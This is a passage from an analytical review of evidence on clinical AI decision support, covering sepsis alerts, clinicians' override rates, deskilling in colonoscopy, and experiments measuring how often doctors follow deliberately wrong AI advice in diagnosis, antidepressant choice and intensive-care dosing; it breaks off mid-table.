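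Boussina and colleagues suggest that the alerts worked by speeding up antibiotics. For an 80-year-old man, their analysis predicts 7.7 hours from arrival to antibiotics if the nurse notified a doctor, and 14.5 hours if the nurse answered that she did not suspect an infection. But nurses presumably notified doctors about the patients who looked infected, whom doctors would have treated sooner anyway. A study of TREWS, another sepsis alert, has the same weakness. In its five hospitals, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower, after adjustment, among patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* points out that the clinicians' responses were not randomised, so other differences between the patients may explain part of the gap.

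Unity Health Toronto's *CHARTWatch AI tool reduces risk of unanticipated death in hospitalized patients* (2024) reports that the risk of unexpected death on a general medicine ward was 26% lower after the hospital introduced an early-warning system. The study was not randomised, so its design is too weak to support the word "reduces" in the title. Early-warning systems can be tested in randomised trials, however. NEJM Journal Watch describes one that assigned 74 hospital units to use a system based on nurses' notes or to go without it. The death rate was 0.55% with the system and 0.95% without it.

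### How often clinicians override alerts, and how often they are right

Clinicians have far more experience with medication alerts than with AI recommendations. Most of these alerts follow fixed rules, such as warning when a patient has a recorded allergy to the prescribed drug. A 2006 review by van der Sijs and colleagues, *Overriding of drug safety alerts in computerized physician order entry*, found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts.

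Nanji and colleagues (2014), in *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients*, also examined whether the overrides were justified. Clinicians had overridden 53% of 157,483 alerts, and reviewers who checked a sample judged about half of those overrides appropriate. The average conceals a large difference between types of alert:

| Type of alert | Alerts overridden | Overrides judged appropriate |
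|---|---|---|
| Recorded allergy | 77% | 92% |
| Drug or dose unsuitable for the patient's kidneys | 78% | 12% |

Clinicians were nearly always right to dismiss an allergy alert and nearly always wrong to dismiss a kidney alert. An auditor who saw only the override rates would think they were handling the two types equally well.

These figures are consistent with alert fatigue, in which staff who see many useless warnings start to dismiss all of them. They do not prove it, since a doctor may also read a kidney alert carefully and wrongly decide that the dose is safe. In either case, wrongly overriding an alert can harm the patient. In a 2018 study of intensive care units, Adrian Wong and colleagues judged 82% of overrides appropriate. They found 16.5 actual or potential drug injuries per 100 inappropriate overrides, compared with 2.7 per 100 appropriate ones.

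A sepsis model whose alerts are right only one time in eight gives staff a reason to stop reading them. Nurses using COMPOSER, a sepsis prediction model, kept answering its alerts, but they received fewer than two a month and the study followed them for only five months.

### Whether clinicians lose skill

A reviewer who has worked with AI for a long time may become worse at judging cases without it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen, which improves detection while the software is on. Sánchez cites a randomised trial in which the share of patients with at least one detected adenoma rose from 40.4% to 54.8% with the software.

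Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before the centres introduced AI and the three months after. Doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

This is another before-and-after comparison, with no group of centres that never adopted AI. The patients may have differed between the two periods, or the doctors may have been busier in the second. Doctors used to having the software mark adenomas might also search less carefully on days without it, in which case they could recover quickly once they knew they had to manage alone. Three months of data cannot distinguish this from a lasting loss of ability.

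In October 2026 Sánchez still cited only this study as evidence of lost skill in colonoscopy, although he had not searched exhaustively. He concludes that the evidence does not establish how large or lasting such effects are. The study also concerns detection, a visual task that doctors repeat many times a day. Choosing a drug or dose draws on different knowledge, so a doctor who spots fewer adenomas without AI may be as good as ever at deciding when to start vasopressin.

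### Errors that pass through review

To measure what reviewers miss, researchers need both the AI's original output and the version the clinician signed. *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) reports on a trial that had both. A children's emergency department randomised 153 patients to receive either a discharge summary assembled from a standard template or one that a language model drafted and a doctor then reviewed. The analysis covered 117 of these patients, 58 of whom had AI drafts.

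Doctors edited 48 of the 58 drafts, so they were clearly reading them, but they caught some types of error more often than others. They removed 18 of 22 statements that had no support in the patient's record but corrected only 6 of 22 abbreviations that the model had expanded wrongly. A doctor who has just seen the child will probably notice an invented symptom, but has to check the original note to spot a wrongly expanded abbreviation, because it is a real medical term in a plausible place. For example, "MS" can stand for morphine sulfate, magnesium sulfate or multiple sclerosis.

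Reviewers rated none of the remaining discrepancies in the doctors' records as seriously consequential. But the trial included only 58 AI-drafted summaries, so the true rate of serious discrepancies could still be as high as about 5%. Families understood the two kinds of summary equally well. The trial covered only documents in one department, so its catch rates may not apply to treatment recommendations. It does show that a count of edits can mislead, because a hospital that knew only that doctors had changed 83% of the drafts might have concluded that its review was thorough.

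Review can also remove correct content. JUCM describes a South Korean study in which six emergency physicians edited AI drafts of discharge notes. On a scale from 1 to 5, the edited notes scored 4.23 for completeness, compared with 4.34 for the unedited drafts and 4.03 for notes the physicians wrote themselves. The loss is small, and some of the deleted content may not have been worth keeping.

### What hospitals record after launch

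Successful review usually leaves even less evidence than failed review. Suppose the pharmacist notices that the septic patient's dose of 17.6 micrograms a minute is too high and calls the doctor, who orders 8. The patient does well and nobody files an incident report. His record shows a correct dose and a normal recovery, as it would if the software had recommended 8. Unless the hospital stores the original recommendation, an auditor cannot count the software's error or the pharmacist's correction.

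A low number of reported injuries is hard to interpret when staff review the software's recommendations. The software may rarely make mistakes, or it may make many that staff catch. The difference matters when a hospital wants to save time by reducing review, because in the second case injuries would rise once pharmacists stopped checking. Even when a reviewer's correction is on file, nobody can be certain that the patient would have been harmed without it, since a nurse might have caught the error later or the patient might have tolerated the dose.

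Running a model silently, as Mass General Brigham and Tufts did, avoids part of this problem. Staff never see the output, so they cannot correct it or be misled by it, and researchers can count the model's errors directly. Silent running cannot show how well staff would have reviewed the output. It is also easiest before launch. Wong and Currey's team would have preferred to run both Epic versions silently, but the hospitals already depended on the alerts. The team had to test the new version while doctors were responding to it, and an alert can prompt the cultures and antibiotics that make a patient count as septic. The rate of sepsis did not change after the switch, so this effect probably changed their results little.

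Few published accounts describe who monitors a model once it is in use. Yesil's *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (2026) summarises a review of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments. Nearly all the projects involved clinicians in development and testing, but no study reported a formal arrangement for clinicians to keep overseeing the system after launch. The title overstates this evidence, because a hospital may have an oversight committee that its researchers did not mention, especially if they finished their paper soon after the launch. Twelve studies are also a small sample, and hospitals that publish about their AI are probably not typical.

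Still, the sepsis studies show that such an arrangement would need to compare a model's scores with patients' diagnoses. Researchers learned how many cases the first Epic model was missing at Michigan by making this comparison for ten months of scores.

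## Written-case experiments in which the AI advice was wrong

A hospital seldom knows which of its software's recommendations were wrong, so it can't count how many of the wrong ones its staff caught. In an experiment, researchers can write the wrong advice, attach it to a written case and count how many clinicians follow it. Most of these experiments therefore measure commission errors, in which clinicians follow wrong advice.

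### Physicians trained to use AI

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, *NEJM AI*, 2026) is a trial of whether training protects doctors against wrong advice from a language model. The 44 participants, all physicians in Pakistan, had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to judge the output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could use ordinary references and choose whether to read GPT-4o's recommendations. One group of 22 was offered error-free recommendations. For the other 22, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of the participants in both groups consulted the AI.

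Three physicians marked the answers without knowing who had received which advice. They gave credit for the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each one, and the proposed next steps. The group with error-free advice scored 84.9% on average, and the group with planted errors scored 73.3%. The doctors' first choice of diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with planted errors. With only 22 doctors in each group, the exact size of these gaps is uncertain.

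The average of 73.3% probably understates the effect of a planted error, because half of that group's cases came with sound advice. If all six cases were equally hard and the group matched the other group's 84.9% on the three cases with sound advice, it would have scored 61.7% on the three with flawed advice (2 × 73.3 − 84.9), which is 23.2 points below the other group. Including physicians who never opened the recommendations also narrows the gap.

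### Harm done and help lost

Those 23.2 points do not measure how much damage the wrong advice did. The comparison group had correct advice, which may have raised its score above what the doctors would have managed alone. The gap therefore has two parts:

gap = (score with right advice − score without advice) + (score without advice − score with wrong advice)

The left bracket is the help that the second group didn't get, and the right bracket is the harm that the wrong advice did. If doctors without AI would have scored 75% on those cases, 9.9 points of the gap are missed help and 13.3 are harm. If they would have scored 62%, the wrong advice did almost no harm. The trial can't distinguish between these possibilities because it had no group without advice. It does show that doctors do worse with a faulty AI than with a good one, which helps a hospital choose between two products. A hospital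 deciding whether to buy any product also needs to know how doctors score without one.

The same difficulty affects a 2026 preprint on neurocritical care, the intensive care of patients with brain injuries and strokes. Hudes, in *Who pays physicians to catch AI medical errors?*, reports that 225 physicians made a harmful choice in 49.4% of the decisions where the AI advice favoured one, compared with 2.0% when the advice was sound. Only two of them detected that someone had tampered with the advice. Since about half of the targeted decisions were not harmful, many physicians must have turned down a bad suggestion without suspecting the system, which would not lead them to report a fault.

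Studies that do include a group without advice disagree about how much of the accuracy gap between right and wrong advice is harm from the wrong advice and how much is lost help from the right advice. Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, randomised 111 medical students. Misleading AI explanations lowered their diagnostic accuracy, while correct explanations gave no significant improvement over no explanation, so most of the gap was harm. A review, *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, describes a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals in which both effects were large. Wrong advice pushed accuracy well below the unaided level, and right advice made a correct decision ten times as likely, though that figure presumably refers to odds, because a probability above 10% can't rise tenfold.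 Qazi's result could therefore be mostly harm or mostly lost help, depending on how hard the cases were for the doctors on their own.

### Choosing an antidepressant

An older experiment made the full comparison for a treatment decision. In August 2019, before ChatGPT, Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues recruited 220 US clinicians, 89% of them psychiatrists, for *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (2021). The advice gave a recommended drug and four alternatives, with the predicted chance that the patient would stay on each. This resembled the output of antidepressant models of that time, but the researchers wrote the recommendations themselves so that they could control which were wrong.

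Each clinician chose a drug in 17 scenarios. Five had no recommendation, eight had a good one and four had a bad one. Five specialists in psychiatric drugs had already rated each of 24 antidepressants as a poor, fair or best choice for each patient, and clinicians scored 0, 50 or 100 accordingly. In one bad recommendation, the software put venlafaxine first for a patient with heart disease caused by high blood pressure, although guidelines prefer other drugs for such patients. Only the top recommendation was wrong, so a clinician who distrusted it could have picked one of the four reasonable alternatives on the screen.

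| | Average score (0–100) |
|---|---|
| Clinicians without a recommendation | 35.7 |
| Clinicians with a good recommendation | 38.4 |
| Clinicians with a bad recommendation | 29.9 |
| Clinicians with any recommendation | 35.6 |
| The recommendations by themselves | 66.7 |

Here the gap between good and bad advice is 8.5 points, of which 2.7 are help and 5.8 are harm. The help was too small to distinguish from chance, while the harm was statistically significant. The advice was right twice as often as it was wrong, but each bad recommendation cost about twice as much as each good one gained, so the clinicians ended up where they had started. If p is the share of recommendations that are right, the average effect of having them is:

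change in score = p × 2.7 − (1 − p) × 5.8

This is zero when p is 0.68, so by this estimate the software would have to be right more than about two-thirds of the time to help these clinicians. The threshold is rough, because the true gain from good advice could be larger than 2.7 or zero.

The same clinicians also relied too little on the AI. If they had accepted every recommendation, they would have scored 66.7, nearly double what they achieved. They ignored most of the good advice and still did worse when the advice was bad. If a hospital tried to fix this by urging staff to trust the software more, it would increase both the help from good advice and the harm from bad advice. Urging caution would reduce both.

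Jacobs and colleagues also varied the explanation that came with each recommendation, and every clinician saw all the types. One type listed four items from the patient's history that had contributed to the prediction, and another gave prescribing rules, such as favouring a sedating drug for someone with insomnia. When the recommendation was bad, the average score was lowest, at 26.2, with the four items of history. When each type of explanation was compared separately with the unaided score, only this one was significantly lower. It was not significantly lower than the score for a bad recommendation with no explanation, 29.8, so the experiment is stronger evidence that such explanations failed to help than that they made things worse.

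Asking clinicians how sure they were would not have revealed the errors. On a scale from 1 to 5, their average confidence was 3.67 without advice, 3.65 with good advice and 3.62 with bad advice, differences that chance could easily explain. They found the bad recommendations slightly less helpful than the good ones (3.40 compared with 3.52). A review process that refers cases to a colleague only when the first clinician feels unsure would have referred about the same share of good and bad decisions.

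The low unaided score is a reason for some caution, because several antidepressants are often reasonable for the same patient and the five specialists who set the standard all came from the north-eastern United States. A clinician who scored 0 disagreed with their consensus, which would not always harm a patient.

### A false label on sixty patients

In all of these experiments, the clinician makes one decision per case and never learns how the patient did. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, gave doctors the chance to discover from patients' results that the AI was wrong, but most did not.

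Physicians were asked to imagine treating a rare disease with an unproven drug still in development. Both the disease and the drug were fictitious, so the physicians couldn't rely on prior knowledge. Each physician saw 60 patients in sequence. An AI had supposedly classified 30 as highly sensitive to the drug (high responders) and 30 as less sensitive (low responders). For each patient, the physician decided whether to treat and immediately saw whether the patient recovered. After the last patient, the physician rated the drug's effectiveness for each type of patient from 0 to 100.

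Patients' labels did not affect their recovery in either experiment. In the first, with 105 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, so the correct rating for both types was the difference, 50. In the second, with 118 other physicians, 70% recovered with or without the drug, so the correct rating was 0. The numbers of recoveries in the table come from multiplying the average treatment rates by these recovery rates.

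| | First experiment: high responders | First experiment: low responders | Second experiment: high responders | Second experiment: low responders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share treated | 89.3% | 55.7% | 78.3% | 36.8% |
| Recoveries among treated patients | 18.8 | 11.7 | 16.4 | 7.7 |
| Recoveries among untreated patients | 0.6 | 2.7 | 4.6 | 13.3 |
| All recoveries, out of 30 patients | 19.4 | 14.4 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
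| Average rating of the drug | 69.5 | 51.0 | 67.6 | 47.2 |
| Correct rating | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |

In the first experiment, the physicians' own decisions made the label look true. They gave the drug to most of the high responders and to just over half of the low responders. Because the drug worked, about 19 of the 30 high responders recovered, compared with about 14 of the 30 low responders. A physician who kept a rough tally would have seen the high responders doing better, as the AI had predicted. This self-fulfilling prediction led to about five fewer recoveries among the low responders per physician.

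When physicians treat one type of patient more often, they also leave fewer untreated patients who could expose the error. To judge what a drug does, a physician has to compare treated patients with untreated ones. In the first experiment, the average physician left only three high responders untreated, and by chance none or two of them could easily have recovered. A physician who treated all 30 had no comparison, so positivity fails, as it did at the imaginary cancer centre.

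A physician who looked only at treated patients could still have noticed that 70% recovered under either label. In the second experiment, the average physician left about 25 of the 60 patients untreated and saw about 18 of them recover, which should have raised doubts about whether the drug worked. Yet physicians rated the drug almost the same in both experiments, although it added 50 percentage points to the recovery rate in the first and nothing in the second. In both, the average rating for high responders was close to 70, the percentage of treated patients who recovered. The physicians may have judged the drug by how often treated patients recovered, without considering how often patients recovered on their own. If so, the average rating of 51 for low responders in the first experiment was right by accident, because the label had lowered a rating that would otherwise have been too high.

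The physicians who treated more low responders also rated the drug higher for them, with a correlation of 0.40 in the first experiment and 0.57 in the second. Vinas and colleagues read this as a sign that giving more doses raises physicians' opinion of the drug. But a higher opinion of the drug could also lead physicians to give more of it, and Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't distinguish between the two explanations.

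It is debatable whether the physicians were irrational. They knew nothing about the disease, nobody told them that the AI was experimental, and medical training teaches doctors to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to. Vinas and colleagues concede that deferring to the label could be sensible in that position. This is a fairly good defence of the difference between the two labels, but a poor one of the second experiment's rating of 47 for low responders, because the AI had labelled these patients as less responsive to the drug and most of the untreated ones got better anyway.

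The task was far simpler than real practice, and the differences could make the error easier or harder to catch. A doctor usually knows the patient's history and other illnesses and has more than two options. But she rarely treats 60 patients with the same disease in a row, and she may wait weeks to learn how each one did. The researchers recruited participants through an online survey platform, and participants reported their own profession. Vinas and colleagues advise caution in applying the results to real decisions.

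### Whether it matters that the advice came from an AI

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu criticized Qazi's trial, arguing that wrong information misleads doctors whatever its source. A colleague's mistaken opinion or a textbook error might have lowered the scores just as much. A drop in scores after bad advice does not by itself show automation bias, because the doctors may not have given the advice extra weight for being automated.

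The objection is correct about what the trial can prove. Testing it would require another group that received the same wrong sentences under a colleague's name, and none of the experiments above had one. Vinas and colleagues come closest by accident, because a year earlier they had run nearly the same task on members of the public without describing the classification as the work of an AI. Those participants also followed the false labels and rated the drug as more effective for the patients labelled as sensitive. This supports the objection only weakly, because the two studies differ in who took part as well as in the source of the label.

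In the first of the two experiments on physicians, neither a favourable general view of AI nor a belief that this system was reliable made any detectable difference to whom the physicians treated. This also suggests that the mistake did not come from a special trust in machines, since otherwise the physicians who trusted machines most should have made it most often. Vinas and colleagues reply that people can hold attitudes they are unaware of, which their questionnaire would have missed.

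The objection makes little difference to the patient, since a wrong diagnosis does the same damage whoever suggested it. A faulty system can also repeat its error in every hospital that uses it, whereas a mistaken colleague usually affects far fewer patients. The objection matters more for the choice of remedy. If doctors trust software too much, it may help to remind them that software makes mistakes. If they are swayed by any plausible suggestion they read, a reminder will do less, and it would be better to have them record their own answer before they see the AI's. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a trial with 72 AI-trained physicians, tested a warning signal, which is a remedy for too much trust in software.

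### Planted errors and real ones

Researchers who plant errors have to make them common, or they would need thousands of cases to observe a few. Half of the recommendations in Qazi's flawed group were wrong, as were a third of those in the antidepressant study. Doctors who see an error every few cases may grow suspicious, though Jacobs and colleagues prevented this by presenting each recommendation as the work of a different model. If a product were wrong once in fifty cases, reviewers would see fewer errors, but they would also have much less reason to stay alert and might catch a smaller share. The experiments therefore give some idea of how clinicians respond to a wrong recommendation, but not of how many patients a deployed system would harm.

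A planted error may also be easier or harder to spot than a natural one, depending on who wrote it. Sivaraman and colleagues avoided this problem by showing critical care physicians the output of their own sepsis model, on cases complex enough to be difficult for the model. Because nobody knows for certain which recommendations were wrong, a panel of sepsis experts had to rate the decisions.

### What experience protects against

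Senior clinicians catch more errors than junior ones in some tasks. Sánchez describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and sorted each into a standard category of suspicion. Each mammogram came with a suggested category, which the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all right, to make the system seem credible, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

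| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 |

The three groups performed almost equally well when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, more experienced readers did better, but even the most experienced got more than half of the mammograms wrong. A department that tracked overall accuracy while its software was working well could conclude that junior readers were as good as senior ones, and would discover the difference when the software failed. As in Qazi's trial, the comparison is with correct advice rather than with no advice, so part of each group's drop in accuracy comes from losing the help of a correct suggestion. That part is probably larger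 for inexperienced readers, who have more to gain from such help.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* likewise reports that junior trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong AI output more often, and that people defer more when the output is hard to check. The difficulty of checking may explain why medical experience helped so little in the experiments with the fictitious drug, where physicians with an average of more than ten years in practice fell for the false labels just as members of the public had. A radiologist can form her own opinion from the mammogram, but these physicians had never heard of the disease and could check the label only by keeping count of the results, a skill that years of seeing patients may not teach. Vinas and colleagues suggest that doctors with research training might do better, but nobody has yet tested this with their task.

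In the antidepressant study, clinicians who said they were not at all familiar with machine learning chose the recommended drug 34% of the time, while those who said they were extremely familiar chose it 5% of the time. Clinicians who claimed more familiarity also tended to score lower, feel more confident and rate the recommendations as more useful, even though they followed them less often. Picking at random from the 24 drugs would match the recommendation about 4% of the time, so some of those who claimed extreme familiarity may have clicked through the survey without considering the questions. It recruited through social media and paid a $20 gift card. If so, their answers are weak evidence of how knowledge of AI affects a careful clinician.

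All the physicians in Qazi's trial had the same 20 hours of training, so the trial did not measure whether training reduced errors. They still did worse when the recommendations were wrong, even though they had 12 minutes for each case and could consult other references.

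## Dosing experiments in intensive care: when clinicians catch bad advice

An intensive care doctor who sees a recommended dose of norepinephrine usually has a rough idea of what she would have given without it. The physicians who followed false labels for a fictitious disease had no such basis for comparison. In experiments on fluids and vasopressors, the two treatments the AI Clinician chooses, doctors caught far more bad advice, although the errors in the most realistic experiment were also unusually easy to spot.

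### How far advice moves a dose

A group at Imperial College London that included developers of the AI Clinician first tested whether its advice changed prescriptions. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, asked 86 intensive care doctors to set hourly doses for 16 patients on a computer. The doctors saw only the clinical data for some patients. For others, they also saw the doses other doctors had given in similar cases, the AI Clinician's dose, or that dose with an explanation.

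Seeing the AI's dose shifted prescriptions by an average of 90 millilitres of fluid an hour and 0.05 micrograms of vasopressor per kilogram per minute. Adding an explanation did not increase the AI's influence, with shifts of 85 and 0.05. Other doctors' doses shifted prescriptions by 70 and 0.04, but chance could explain the difference. The explanation listed the five measurements on which the patient was most typical of the group the software had put him in, and several doctors said the list made little physiological sense. Doctors who rated the explanations as useful followed the explained advice no more closely than the rest.

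The study could not show whether the new doses were better, because nobody knows the best dose for a given patient with sepsis. For their next experiment, the researchers wrote recommendations that most specialists would call dangerous.

### Unsafe doses on a simulated ward

*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. Each of 38 physicians treated six patients with sepsis. The physician examined the patient, set doses of fluid and norepinephrine for the next hour, saw the AI's recommendation and could then change the doses. The researchers then asked whether the physician would stop the recommendation if a machine were about to carry it out.

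Four of the six recommendations each physician saw were safe. The other two were extreme underdoses or overdoses, such as a large increase in vasopressor for a patient whose blood pressure was already high and whose heart valves were infected and leaking. The physicians made 228 decisions in total, 76 of them about unsafe advice.

| | After unsafe advice | After safe advice |
|---|---|---|
| Physician would stop the recommendation | 83% (95% interval 75 to 91) | 29% (21 to 37) |
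| Physician wanted a senior or second opinion | 57% | 36% |
| Either of these | 92% | Not reported |

The paper's abstract compares 92% for unsafe advice with 29% for safe advice, but only the first figure includes requests for a second opinion. Including those requests for safe advice would raise the second figure to at least 36%.

Physicians with less than five years in intensive care asked for a second opinion in 70% of decisions, and more experienced ones in 28%. With these requests included, the two groups stopped or escalated about the same share of unsafe advice (94% and 91%). The nurse also made three scripted attempts to change one of each physician's two decisions about unsafe advice. Only two of the 38 physicians, both junior, gave in and accepted a dose they had meant to stop.

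Stopping a recommendation did not always mean ignoring it. Festor and colleagues measured the pull of the advice as:

influence = (final dose − first dose) ÷ (recommended dose − first dose)

Suppose a doctor first chooses 0.20 micrograms per kilogram per minute, the AI recommends 0.60, and she changes her dose to 0.28. She has moved 0.08 of the 0.40 between her first dose and the AI's, so her influence score is 0.2. She would get the same score if the AI recommended 0.25 and she moved to 0.21. The average score did not differ significantly between safe and unsafe advice, so extreme recommendations could change prescriptions more because they were further from the doctors' initial doses. The average change in vasopressor dose was 0.08 after unsafe advice and 0.01 after safe advice. The physicians who moved most towards an unsafe dose tended to be those who asked for help, which would have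 given a senior colleague a chance to correct the dose.

The physicians' first doses varied widely for the same patient, which makes the 29% less surprising. A safe recommendation can be far from what a particular doctor would give. If she stops it and gives her own safe dose, the patient may be no worse off.

Several features of the experiment probably raised the 83%:

- The unsafe doses were deliberately extreme. When the team tried out the cases on other intensive care doctors, they agreed with 93% of the safe and unsafe labels. Festor and colleagues acknowledge that this may have exaggerated how often doctors would stop bad advice.
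- The briefing told physicians that the tool had done well on past records but that nobody had evaluated it prospectively, which gave them a reason to be careful.
- There was no time pressure, and no other patients were waiting.
- The researchers asked about every recommendation. Where a real system acts unless someone intervenes, the doctor has to notice the problem without being asked.

### What the doctors looked at

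The physicians wore eye-tracking glasses, which produced usable recordings for 19 of the 38. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) counted fixations, the moments when the eyes rest on one spot. Physicians fixated on the AI screen an average of 962 times when the advice was unsafe and 704 times when it was safe. Most of the difference came from fixations on the recommendation. Each of the four explanations drew about 94 fixations with unsafe advice and 75 with safe advice, but with only 19 people, that gap could not be distinguished from chance. Physicians also did not look back at the chart, monitor or patient significantly more after an unsafe recommendation.

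This fits the idea that clinicians recognised a bad dose by comparing it with their own and did not need to investigate further. It is weaker evidence about whether explanations help, because each patient's explanations were the same whether the recommendation was safe or unsafe. Reading them more closely could not have exposed the error. A good explanation might do better, but this experiment did not test one.

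*Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (He, Ying and colleagues, 2026) includes a small study of how AI advice affects clinicians' insulin dosing. Specialists first corrected the software's explanations until they made medical sense. Eight clinicians then set doses for 40 cases. Compared with an expert panel's doses, their average error was 1.14 units without AI, 1.01 with the AI's dose, and 0.89 with the dose and explanation. The further improvement from adding the explanation was not statistically significant. The clinicians also saw the same cases each time, at least a week apart, so familiarity may explain some of the improvement. When the researchers substituted nonsensical explanations in ten cases, the benefit shrank and sometimes reversed, especially for junior clinicians. The clinicians' confidence is also a concern,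 because it rose from 7.2 to 8.5 out of 10 with the AI's dose and explanation, and it rose even among senior clinicians, whose accuracy hardly changed.

### Review as a filter

The number of unsafe recommendations that get past doctors depends on both the 83% catch rate and how many unsafe recommendations the AI makes. Suppose an AI makes 1,000 recommendations and 50 are unsafe. If doctors behave as they did on the simulated ward, they stop about 42 of the 50 and let 8 through. They also stop 29% of the 950 safe ones, or about 275. The unsafe share falls from 5% of all recommendations to 1.2% of those that go ahead. The interval around the 83% is wide, so anywhere from about 4 to 13 unsafe doses could get through.

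The share of stopped recommendations that really were unsafe depends heavily on how common unsafe advice is. If u is the unsafe share of all recommendations:

share of stops that are right = 0.83u ÷ (0.83u + 0.29(1 − u))

| Unsafe recommendations per 1,000 | Unsafe ones stopped | Unsafe ones let through | Safe ones stopped | Share of stops that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 333 (as in the experiment) | 276 | 57 | 193 | 59% |
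| 50 | 42 | 8 | 275 | 13% |
| 20 | 17 | 3 | 284 | 6% |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 289 | 1% |

As the software improves, fewer patients are harmed, but the doctors still have almost as much work. If five in every 1,000 recommendations were unsafe, they would still stop nearly 300, almost all of them safe. This mainly wastes time if the doctors' own doses are as good as the software's. If the software's doses are better, patients also lose much of the benefit.

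If requests for a second opinion count as catches, the number of unsafe recommendations that get through falls from 8 to 4 out of 50. At the rates in the experiment, though, doctors would ask for about 370 second opinions per 1,000 recommendations. The AI would not be the main cause of these requests, since doctors wanted a second opinion in 40% of cases before seeing any advice. But asking had no downside in the simulation, and few units could provide a senior doctor for more than a third of hourly dosing decisions.

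The row with 20 unsafe recommendations is close to an estimate of the AI Clinician's rate. Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, defined four dangerous choices, such as giving the highest vasopressor dose to a patient with high blood pressure, or giving no vasopressor and little or no fluid to a patient with very low blood pressure. In past records, the AI Clinician would have made one of these choices at 20,079 of 984,269 points (2.0%), and doctors had made one at 2.2%. Retraining the software with a penalty for such choices lowered its rate to 1.9%.

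Those figures also show why the 83% may not carry over to practice. When patients' average blood pressure was below 55, doctors had given no vasopressor and little or no fluid 54% of the time. Some may have overlooked the low pressure, while others may have tolerated it because the patient was otherwise fairly well. Either way, many doctors would probably accept the same treatment if software recommended it.

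Doctors may also catch a smaller share of unsafe recommendations when these are rare. The table assumes that doctors are as alert when one recommendation in 50 is unsafe as when one in three is. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), people sorting items missed a larger share of the targets and raised fewer false alarms as targets became rarer. In one version of the task, they missed more than half when targets made up 10% of the items. If doctors caught only half of 20 unsafe recommendations, 10 would get through instead of 3. Doctors might also stop fewer safe recommendations, which would make the review look more efficient even though it caught fewer unsafe ones.

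### A model that did worse in complex cases

The Imperial researchers invented their unsafe doses, but Sivaraman and colleagues studied the advice of a working model, including its actual mistakes. Their model finds the 100 past cases most similar to the patient and groups them by treatment, with four options for fluids and three for vasopressors. It then recommends the treatment whose group had the lowest death rate.

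This method is vulnerable to confounding by indication. If doctors mostly stopped vasopressors in patients who were already recovering, that group will have a low death rate, and the model may recommend stopping the drug for someone who still needs it. Some groups will also be tiny, since the 100 cases are split among up to 12 treatments.

The researchers first used off-policy evaluation to compare the model's choices with doctors' past choices for 6,928 patients. The reward was +15 for survival and −15 for death, with small adjustments as organ failure improved or worsened.

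| Patients | Number | Model's value minus doctors' value (95% interval) | Advantage compared with other patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 6,928 | 2.97 (1.22 to 4.61) | |
| Plausible treatments very different from one another | 2,767 | −1.43 (−4.21 to 1.83) | Significantly smaller |
| Abnormal results in at least five body systems or types of test | 1,465 | −2.98 (−6.24 to 1.38) | Significantly smaller |
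| Many plausible treatments | 1,104 | −1.70 (−4.97 to 3.72) | Smaller, but not significantly |
| Severe organ failure | 1,819 | 2.37 (−1.28 to 5.37) | About the same |

The model therefore did better than past doctors overall but lost its advantage in two kinds of complex case, though it did not do significantly worse than the doctors in any group. Severe illness alone made little difference, so conflicting signs and competing options seem to explain the lost advantage. Doctors might also most want help in these cases. In interviews for an earlier study by the same research team, *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (2026), clinicians said AI was unlikely to change decisions that guidelines already determine. Several noted that other doctors might approach fluids differently from them, and one suggested that predicting whether a patient would respond to fluid could help structure those decisions.

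### One recommendation, several options or a warning

Sivaraman and colleagues then gave 228 US critical care physicians six complex cases based on real patients. Each physician handled four to six of the cases, choosing among 14 to 16 treatments. They had no AI advice on one case, picked at random. Five sepsis experts had rated every treatment from 1 (most likely to harm) to 7 (most likely to help) without seeing the model's output. A decision counted as optimal if the physician chose a treatment with the highest rating for that patient. Each patient had between one and four such treatments.

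The researchers randomised the physicians to one of three kinds of advice, all from the same model. One group saw a single recommended treatment, another saw two or three options to consider, and the third saw one to three options to avoid. To estimate what would have happened if everyone had followed the advice, the researchers sampled from the unaided decisions that agreed with it.

| Advice | Optimal decisions | Optimal decisions if physicians had always obeyed |
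|---|---|---|
| Recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
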